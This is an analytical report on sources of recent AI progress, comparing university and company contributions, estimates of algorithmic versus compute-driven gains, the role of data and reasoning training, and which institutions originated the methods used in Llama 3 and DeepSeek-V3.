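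Some academics may also prefer work that needs less computing. Across 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, Besiroglu and colleagues found that when compute-related words became 10 percent more common in a topic's abstracts, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.7 percent, and by 2.8 percent in language modelling. High costs may have driven academics out of these subjects. But they also point out that academics have more varied interests than companies and may find little scientific novelty in improving a well-explored technique, which could explain the correlation too.

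### University computing today

Academic researchers still have far less hardware than frontier labs. The largest frontier training runs use 100,000 chips or more. In a survey cited by Allen and Taufer, the typical academic AI researcher could use about four, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

Academic groups are limited by staffing as well as money. Large clusters of chips need specialist engineers to keep them running, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic groups, where doctoral students often work alone or in small teams, seldom employ them. Of the academic models in their dataset that learned from unlabelled data, the largest was ProtT5-XXL, a model of proteins. Although its developers trained it on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, they used less than 1 percent of the compute behind the largest company model.

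The United States has tried to widen access through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computers, data and models from public agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 and counts more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators nationwide in its first two and a half years, or roughly 360 a year.

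In September 2026 the agency began turning the pilot into a permanent service. It awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with its counterpart in Texas. The award averages $7 million a year. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* describes it as funding for operations, management and coordination that excludes research and new infrastructure, so none of it buys chips. Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when the agency announced the competition for the award, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million*. The center may make existing machines easier to use, but it will not by itself give universities many more of them.

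Public computing also tends to go to universities that already have the most resources. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 percent of users on the national systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. The foundation's award for ACCESS, the programme that now allocates time on these systems, ends in 2027.

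Most academics adapt to the shortage by studying models that companies have already trained. Among the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues examined, 49 percent dealt with how finished models run, 36 percent with post-training, and only 13 percent with pre-training, which needs the most computing. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Universities thus benefit from spillovers from companies, the reverse of what advocates of public science usually describe.

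The typical accepted paper used four GPUs, and Hao and colleagues found no clear difference in GPU numbers between academic and company papers. This is surprising because companies own so much computing hardware. One possible reason is that companies publish their smaller projects but not the details of frontier training. Poor reporting may also hide a difference, since only about 17 percent of papers stated how many GPUs they used. When the team surveyed authors, 46 percent of those whose papers gave a number said they had used more GPUs than they reported.

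More computing does not guarantee an influential paper. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with greater total processing power tended to receive more citations, but that the number of GPUs was only modestly related to citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading language-processing conferences and reached the conclusion in its title. A small laboratory that cannot build a frontier model can still produce an idea that others want to use.

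### What the counts leave open

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, and no plausible correction to the model counts would change that. On this point, the evidence that company laboratories now produce most of the advances is very strong.

The evidence is much weaker if "advances" means new methods. Epoch AI records each model under the organisations that built it, wherever its methods came from. If a company built one model entirely with published university methods and another entirely with its own, each would add one to industry's total. Publication shares can instead overstate academia's contribution, because a university paper adds to academia's share even if no developer ever uses it. Finding out who supplied the ideas requires tracing each method in current models back to the people who developed it.

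## How much recent progress comes from scaling and how much from better methods

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the recent progress in AI comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. They generally find that better methods and data contribute something, but they disagree widely about how much. The more methods contribute, the more it matters who invents them. If larger training runs explained nearly all recent progress, it would matter little who invents new methods, and science would speed AI up mainly by improving chips.

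### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it did not train on. A model that predicts text well can also compress it into less space. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in building better compressors is the key to understanding advances in AI.

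Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential scaling law for language models in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected it in 2022 with a law known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test it. The Chinchilla formula is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in its training data. No model's loss can fall below 1.69, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data.

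If the developer divides compute optimally between model size and training data, each tenfold increase in compute closes about 30 percent of the gap between the loss and its floor. A training run of 10²² operations reaches a loss of about 2.14, a run of 10²³ reaches 2.00 and a run of 10²⁴ reaches 1.91. Scaling therefore brings predictable gains, but each one requires ten times as much compute as the last.

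The formula holds only for the methods and data used in the original experiments. Better methods or data can let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, and this reduction in compute is software progress.

### Two ways to estimate software progress

To estimate software progress, researchers need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones.

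One way to measure progress in methods is to track the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

This approach is simple, but it often relies on a handful of models and can give absurd results. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

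The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. In its simplest form, the model is

score = a × log₁₀(C) + b × t

where C is training compute and t is the release date in years. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 10 points to a model's score (a = 10), and that models with equal compute gain 5 points a year (b = 5). A year of software progress is then worth half of a tenfold increase in compute, on a logarithmic scale. That makes software progress 10^(5/10), or about 3.2 times a year.

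Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the compute language models need in 2024, using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the period. The estimate covers only pre-training.

Because benchmarks are short-lived, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many of them on one numerical scale, so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Its main estimate of progress from better methods is a factor of 6 a year. A simpler regression gives 20 and a direct comparison of models gives 10, so the choice of technique can more than triple the estimate.

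The highest estimates measure how fast developers catch up with what others have achieved. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year from models released between 2023 and 2025. Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer can distil a small model from a stronger one.

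The researcher Parker Whitfill has raised a serious objection to the statistical approach, which assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Some developers are well ahead of others, and the quality of their methods may affect how much compute they use. If developers with better methods also train larger models, the calculation attributes to compute some gains that came from methods. If they train smaller models instead, the error is reversed. Whitfill found that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale. That would mean growth of about 1.13 times a year instead of 3 times.

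| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, with some post-training | 16 to 60 times | – |
| Anson Ho's judgement, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The last row gives Ho's best guess, with an 80 percent interval, after reviewing this literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho considers the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks that software progress is likely severalfold a year. As a check, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies software progress by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

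Published estimates of algorithmic progress may agree by accident rather than confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of a 3- to 4-fold gain per year. Two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one, and these costs can fall for different reasons.

### Dividing the credit

If training compute grows 4.1 times a year and the efficiency of methods grows 3 times, effective compute grows 12.3 times. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is with logarithms:

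compute's share = ln 4.1 / (ln 4.1 + ln 3) = 1.41 / (1.41 + 1.10) = 56%

The figure of 4.1 is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the yearly growth factor in training compute for notable models. That growth came partly from better chips and partly from higher spending. No comparable estimate covers 2026, but growth has probably slowed, since Ho observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. The last column of the table below shows how the shares would change if training compute only doubled each year, a rate chosen for illustration.

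| Software progress per year | Compute's share if training compute grows 4.1 times a year | Compute's share if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 times | 92% | 85% |
| 2 times | 67% | 50% |
| 3 times | 56% | 39% |
| 6 times | 44% | 28% |
| 10 times | 38% | 23% |
| 50 times | 27% | 15% |

If training compute grows at the older rate, compute and software contribute similar amounts under all three central estimates. Only Whitfill's extreme case comes close to supporting the view that scaling explains nearly all progress. If compute growth has slowed, software accounts for most of the recent gain as long as it improves by more than 2 times a year.

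These shares depend on the assumption that compute and methods are independent, meaning that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Experiments suggest that the most important methods save different proportions in small and large runs.

### Methods that work better at scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they ran ablations on a small transformer, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and retraining the model. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights), the way the model represents word order, and the normalisation steps that keep numbers in the network within a manageable range.

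Most of these improvements saved less than a factor of two, and some saved almost nothing. They also overlapped. The separate gains, including the change from an older network design, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the team measured a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token, brought the total to about 76-fold. This left a gap of roughly 290-fold unexplained.

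The team then tested whether some methods save more compute as runs get larger. They compared three kinds of model at a range of sizes:

- an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the transformer
- a "retro" transformer with four of its components returned to early designs
- a modern transformer

The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and all of them learned from the same collection of web text. For each kind, the team fitted a curve of the form

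loss = 1.9 + k × C^(−α)

A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so later refinements to the design gave a roughly constant compute saving. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as runs grow. These exponents imply that making a modern transformer's training run ten times larger multiplies its compute saving over an LSTM by about 2.4.

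In the measurements, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The team extrapolated a roughly 77-fold saving at the compute typical of notable models in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced.

Correcting Kaplan's 2020 scaling law also became more valuable as training runs grew, because following it did little harm in small runs but wasted more and more compute in large ones. Under that law, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. Under Chinchilla, the corrected law, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

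Gundlach and colleagues then projected all these gains to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, scaled by the 2020 law | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's law to Chinchilla | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

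Two changes account for 88 percent of the gain that the team could reconstruct. The reconstructed gain equals growth of about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 in Ho's 2024 data, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data may explain some of that.

The result changes what a figure such as "3 times a year" means. If researchers had invented nothing after the modern transformer but companies had kept enlarging their training runs, efficiency would still have risen relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of identical transformers with mixture-of-experts layers would appear to improve by about 63 percent a year against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary modern transformer. Some of the progress that the logarithmic split attributes to software therefore comes from compute.

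The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the projection to 2023 spans about five orders of magnitude. When the team varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, even though the curves were set to match measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to over 2 million times. The two large changes still made up most of the gain in these tests, so the finding that progress was concentrated is better supported than the estimate of a 3,360-fold total gain.

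The 352-fold saving may also overstate the transformer's advantage, because it is measured against a large LSTM that nobody had reason to build. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at scale but have put little effort into doing the same for LSTMs.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought objects in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the distortion is small if a company compares this year's methods with last year's instead of with a design from 2012. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the measured gain is about 3.3 times. If the company tested the new methods at the 2025 scale, it might find a gain of 2.5 times. Scale would inflate the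 estimate, but most of the gain would be real.

Davidson's argument seems right for yearly comparisons within a company, though only the companies have the data to check it. Gundlach's finding applies more to long-run estimates such as the 22,000-fold figure, which compare modern models with obsolete designs.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not measure improvements in data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that these improvements explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers once trained models on lightly filtered web pages, but they now carefully select and rewrite text, generate large amounts of it with other models, and pay specialists to produce more.

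Ho finds this plausible because the designs of older and newer models look too similar to explain the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If software efficiency improves tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet both models are transformers.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model, though mainly for developers behind the frontier. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute.

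Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the effect of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each of several years from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They combined old and new recipes with old and new data, trained models using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

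Replacing the oldest data with the newest cut the compute a model needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12. Using the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of these gains combined. Changing both at once cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or roughly 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44. The compute savings from better data and better recipes therefore overlap considerably, much as those from the components in Gundlach's ablations did.

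The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment leaves out the switch to that design, the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Both studies found only modest gains from later changes to model design, a factor of 3.7 in one and 2.6 in the other (excluding the correction to the scaling law). Together they suggest that the transformer produced most of the early gains, and that better data later contributed more than refinements to the design.

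Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant. Many new methods save little compute but make large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down or by fitting the work into a chip's memory. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. The largest runs in the experiment used a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ operations that now count as a large frontier run, so the two-thirds share may not hold at the frontier. The experiment also excluded text that models generate and text that companies buy from experts, both of which could make data more important at the frontier.

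### Reasoning training

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when the first of these reasoning models appeared.

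The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company appears to have sped up once, as we would expect if both adopted the same kind of training at different times. But many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research, and the public scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

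Companies' internal figures separate reasoning training from pre-training more clearly. OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models in November 2026. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the same measure for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pre-training loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, so if two models have the same loss but different capabilities, something other than pre-training loss must account for the difference. The table uses figures that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

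| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite a much lower loss. Larger or better pre-training cannot explain these differences.

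This is strong evidence that post-training matters, but weaker evidence that methods matter more than compute, because reinforcement learning also uses compute and companies can scale it up as they did pre-training. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models improved as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. These models also cost more to run, because they produce far more text for each answer. Public data on post-training compute are too sparse to show how much of the gain came from better techniques and how much from more compute.

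The effects of better data and better methods are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work well partly because better data had made the starting models good enough to sometimes get answers right. Millidge also names some recent advances that do not depend mainly on data, including new attention designs at the Chinese company DeepSeek and an optimizer called Muon.

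### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Kaplan also writes in the article that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities over the past few years, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far fewer, and some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

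This is the most direct evidence available, because Anthropic knows how much compute its models used and outsiders have to guess. If outsiders overestimated the size of many recent models, they must also have underestimated the quality of their software, so existing estimates of software progress may be too low for Anthropic.

However, the statement covers most of the year's models, not all of them. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan also appears to use "algorithmic progress" to mean everything other than the size of the training run, which could include better data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has an interest in this argument too, because since June 2026 it has urged lawmakers to lower the compute threshold at which safety rules apply, and the article supports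 its case that compute alone is a poor guide to capability.

OpenAI's figures suggest that pre-training itself has improved faster recently. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute behind these models, so larger runs may explain part of the change. The company's capability scores have not accelerated as much.

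### Whether scaling alone explains progress

Recent progress comes from both scaling and better methods. gpt-oss-20b is much more capable than GPT-3, although both used the same amount of training compute, and o3 far outperformed GPT-4o at almost equal pre-training loss. By central estimates, better software supplied between two-fifths and three-fifths of the growth in effective compute while training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Since 2025, it has probably supplied more than half.

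Better methods still depend on compute, though. The most valuable ones up to 2023 were valuable because companies kept building larger models, and companies also need compute to find new ones. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones, so someone has to pay for the large tests. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all use it.

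Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this relationship:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a company that quadruples its research compute but keeps the same staff makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are one modeller's assumption, but if they are roughly right, the rapid growth in companies' research compute explains a good part of the recent progress attributed to software in the logarithmic split.

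Thousands of papers on language models appeared between 2012 and 2023, but one new network design and one corrected formula seem to account for most of the measured improvement in pre-training. Science's contribution to frontier models therefore came largely from a few very influential papers, while the average paper had very little effect.

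## Who developed the methods used in recent models

Most leading developers now keep their methods secret, but Meta and DeepSeek described theirs in detail when they released Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced the pre-training methods in both models to the papers that introduced them. Of the 36 methods it catalogued, 29 came from companies and seven from universities.

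### How Barnett compiled the catalogue

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued the methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models they build on, to find out whether limits on computing power would slow the discovery of better methods. He included a method only if the developers used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. Llama 3 accounts for 24 of the methods and DeepSeek-V3 for 17, with five in both.

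For each method, Barnett recorded the sector and country of the original paper's authors and estimated how much computing the experiments took. The table below counts the sector entries by type of method.

| Type of method | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 1 | 7 |
| Data and tokenization (splitting text into tokens) | 2 | 2 |
| Cheaper or faster calculation | 2 | 5 |
| Scaling laws | 0 | 2 |
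| Spreading training across many chips | 1 | 8 |
| Training procedure | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 29 |

Companies dominate most where the work needs many chips. These are the seven university methods:

| Method | Year | Main universities | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Stanford | Gives different jobs to different groups of threads on a chip |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Edinburgh | Builds a vocabulary of tokens by merging frequent pairs of characters |
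| AdamW | 2017 | Freiburg | Adjusts the weights during training while keeping them from growing too large |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Edinburgh, Zurich | Keeps numbers inside the network in a manageable range |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford, Buffalo | Calculates attention with less traffic to and from memory |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | Berkeley | Splits a very long text across several chips |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Washington and others | Ends pre-training on the best text |

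Three of the seven came from Britain, Germany and Switzerland, so American science budgets are only part of the story even for university research.

### Papers with authors from both sectors

Barnett assigns each paper to a single sector, which hides many collaborations. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) halved the memory needed to run a large model by storing more than 99.9 percent of values in eight bits and keeping a few unusually large ones in sixteen. Barnett counts it as a company method, but its first author, Tim Dettmers, was at the University of Washington, and other authors worked at Facebook, the AI company Hugging Face and a French university.

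Researchers at Nvidia, Microsoft and Stanford combined three ways of dividing a model among GPUs in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). They ran training steps for a model with a trillion weights on 3,072 GPUs, at 52 percent of the GPUs' theoretical maximum speed.

Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021) designed *ZeRO-Offload* to let people with one GPU train large models. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, mostly for the optimizer's records. The team moved those records and the weight updates to the CPU and left the heavier calculations on the GPU. They could then train a model with 13 billion weights on a single GPU, about ten times the previous limit. Jie Ren, the first author, was at the University of California, Merced, and several co-authors were at Microsoft.

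Three more company entries also have university authors:

- *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), from DeepSeek and Peking University, spreads work evenly among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model by adjusting each part's chance of selection according to its recent load.
- *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), a mixture-of-experts design, has authors from DeepSeek and the universities of Peking, Tsinghua and Nanjing.
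- *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, comes from Meta and two French institutions.

A fair recount must also move some papers the other way. The project behind annealing on high-quality data now counts as mixed because it had authors from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute as well as universities. In the recount below, papers stay in the company column if their only university authors did the work at the company. The Transformer paper stays there because its University of Toronto author did the research at Google. *GQA* (2023), a Google Research method that makes attention faster when a model produces text, also stays there.

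| Way of counting | University only | Mixed | Company only | Share with a university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's sector column | 7 | – | 29 | 19% |
| Mixed papers counted separately | 6 | 7 | 23 | 36% |
| Same, without Meta's and DeepSeek's methods in their own models | 6 | 5 | 16 | 41% |

The recount also changes the trend. In Barnett's column, universities supplied four of the ten methods from before 2020 and three of the 26 since, a fall from 40 to 12 percent. If mixed papers count too, the later share is nine of 26, or 35 percent. The numbers are small, but university researchers seem to have moved into joint projects with companies more than they stopped contributing.

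### Counting methods by importance

Universities look less important when we weight methods by how much compute they saved. Google developed the Transformer and DeepMind developed the Chinchilla scaling law, and together these two methods account for 88 percent of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

However, that measure counts only reductions in the number of operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the operation count, and that methods for spreading training across chips make large runs feasible. The 88 percent calculation includes little or none of the benefit of these methods, although a developer could hardly train a frontier model without some of them.

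The calculation also leaves out better data, where universities have done more. DataComp-LM, the university-led project behind the annealing entry, built and tested collections of training text. Gundlach and colleagues note that its researchers reported a tenfold gain in training efficiency from their best collection, while most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. If better data explains much of recent progress, this project may matter more than several of the network refinements in the catalogue.

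The company papers also drew on earlier university research. The Transformer's central mechanism, attention, came from a university group. The Transformer team trained their model with Adam, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma of the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto published in 2014. The Transformer was a very valuable advance by Google's researchers, but its importance does not show that they could have made it without university science.

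### What the catalogue misses

Some omissions make universities look more important than they are. The catalogue covers only models with public documentation, so it excludes methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use but have never described. Most of these methods probably came from the companies' own staff, since university researchers usually publish their work.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods listed for its model. The catalogue also has two entries each for multi-token prediction and for fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap in a text. Each second entry is DeepSeek's version or test of a method that another company had published. Removing these two duplicates from the original count would leave 34 methods, of which seven,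 or 21 percent, came from universities.

The catalogue leaves out the earlier research behind each method. For example, it includes AdamW but not Adam, and RMSNorm but not layer normalization, the more complex method that Ba and two colleagues at Toronto published in 2016. It also omits residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that make very deep networks trainable, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015. Adding earlier work would give both sectors more credit, but probably universities more, because they did most of the early research on neural networks.

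Developers also stop citing methods that have become standard, so a count based on citations can leave them out. The catalogue lists FlashAttention as a method only in Llama 3, but DeepSeek's report on its V2 model describes attention code built on FlashAttention-2.

### Post-training and reasoning

Barnett deliberately left out post-training, which has contributed much of the progress since 2024. No comparable catalogue of post-training methods exists, but the developers of the best-known ones are easy to identify.

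Christiano and colleagues described learning from human preferences in a 2017 paper from OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and DeepMind. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Academic groups had tried simpler versions of the idea, but the paper showed that it could work with deep networks and a manageable amount of human feedback.

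In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to skip both the second network and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of answers by minimising

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move away from its starting point. The loss starts at 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Meta used DPO to post-train Llama 3.

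Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. When they showed a model a few examples with written-out reasoning, it reasoned step by step through new problems and solved more of them. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights. Few universities could run models of that size at the time, so an academic group might have tried the same idea on a small model and dropped it.

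For reinforcement learning on its reasoning models, DeepSeek often uses a procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues from DeepSeek, Tsinghua and Peking University published in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns a score relative to the group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives 16 answers, of which four are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. GRPO scores the correct answers +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO also saves memory and computing because it does without the extra network that older methods usually needed to estimate how good an answer was likely to be.

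In reinforcement learning, the rewards can come from automatic checks of the model's answers. OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 how well reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, but did not publish its training method. Two months later, Lambert and colleagues from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published Tülu 3, an open recipe with checkable rewards. DeepSeek described large-scale training of this kind in its R1 report in January 2025. Researchers at Stanford and Google had introduced a related method in 2022, in which a model learns from those of its own explanations that led to correct answers.

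| Method | Year of main papers | Authors' institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | Google |
| DPO | 2023 | Stanford |
| GRPO | 2024 | DeepSeek, Tsinghua, Peking University |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 2024–2025 | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington; DeepSeek |

University researchers contributed to three of the five methods in the table, but these are famous methods rather than a representative sample. The table also covers only published work, so it leaves out the training methods that OpenAI almost certainly developed for o1 before the open papers appeared.

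### From a Stanford paper to standard software

FlashAttention is a university method that quickly reached large models. Attention compares every token in a text with every other token, so each attention calculation on a text of 8,192 tokens produces about 67 million scores. Older software wrote all these scores to the GPU's main memory and then read them back. Modern GPUs calculate much faster than they move data to and from main memory, so the processors spent much of their time waiting for data.

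Tri Dao and four colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo solved this problem in May 2022 by processing the scores in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. Attention has to turn the scores into proportions, and the software does this without having all of them at once by keeping a running total and correcting it whenever a larger score appears.

For example, if the scores are 1, 2 and 3, the largest score after the first two is 2 and the running total is e⁻¹ + 1, or 1.37. When the software reaches the 3, it multiplies the old total by e⁻¹ and adds 1, which gives 1.50. Calculating with all three scores at once gives the same total, e⁻² + e⁻¹ + 1. FlashAttention therefore produces the same result as ordinary attention apart from rounding, so developers could adopt it without worrying that it would make their models worse.

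Dao's group built on earlier work. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had shown in December 2021 that attention needs far less memory than people assumed, and the group started from attention code that Nvidia had released publicly. Its funders included the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and several companies. In one test, the group trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a widely used implementation did.

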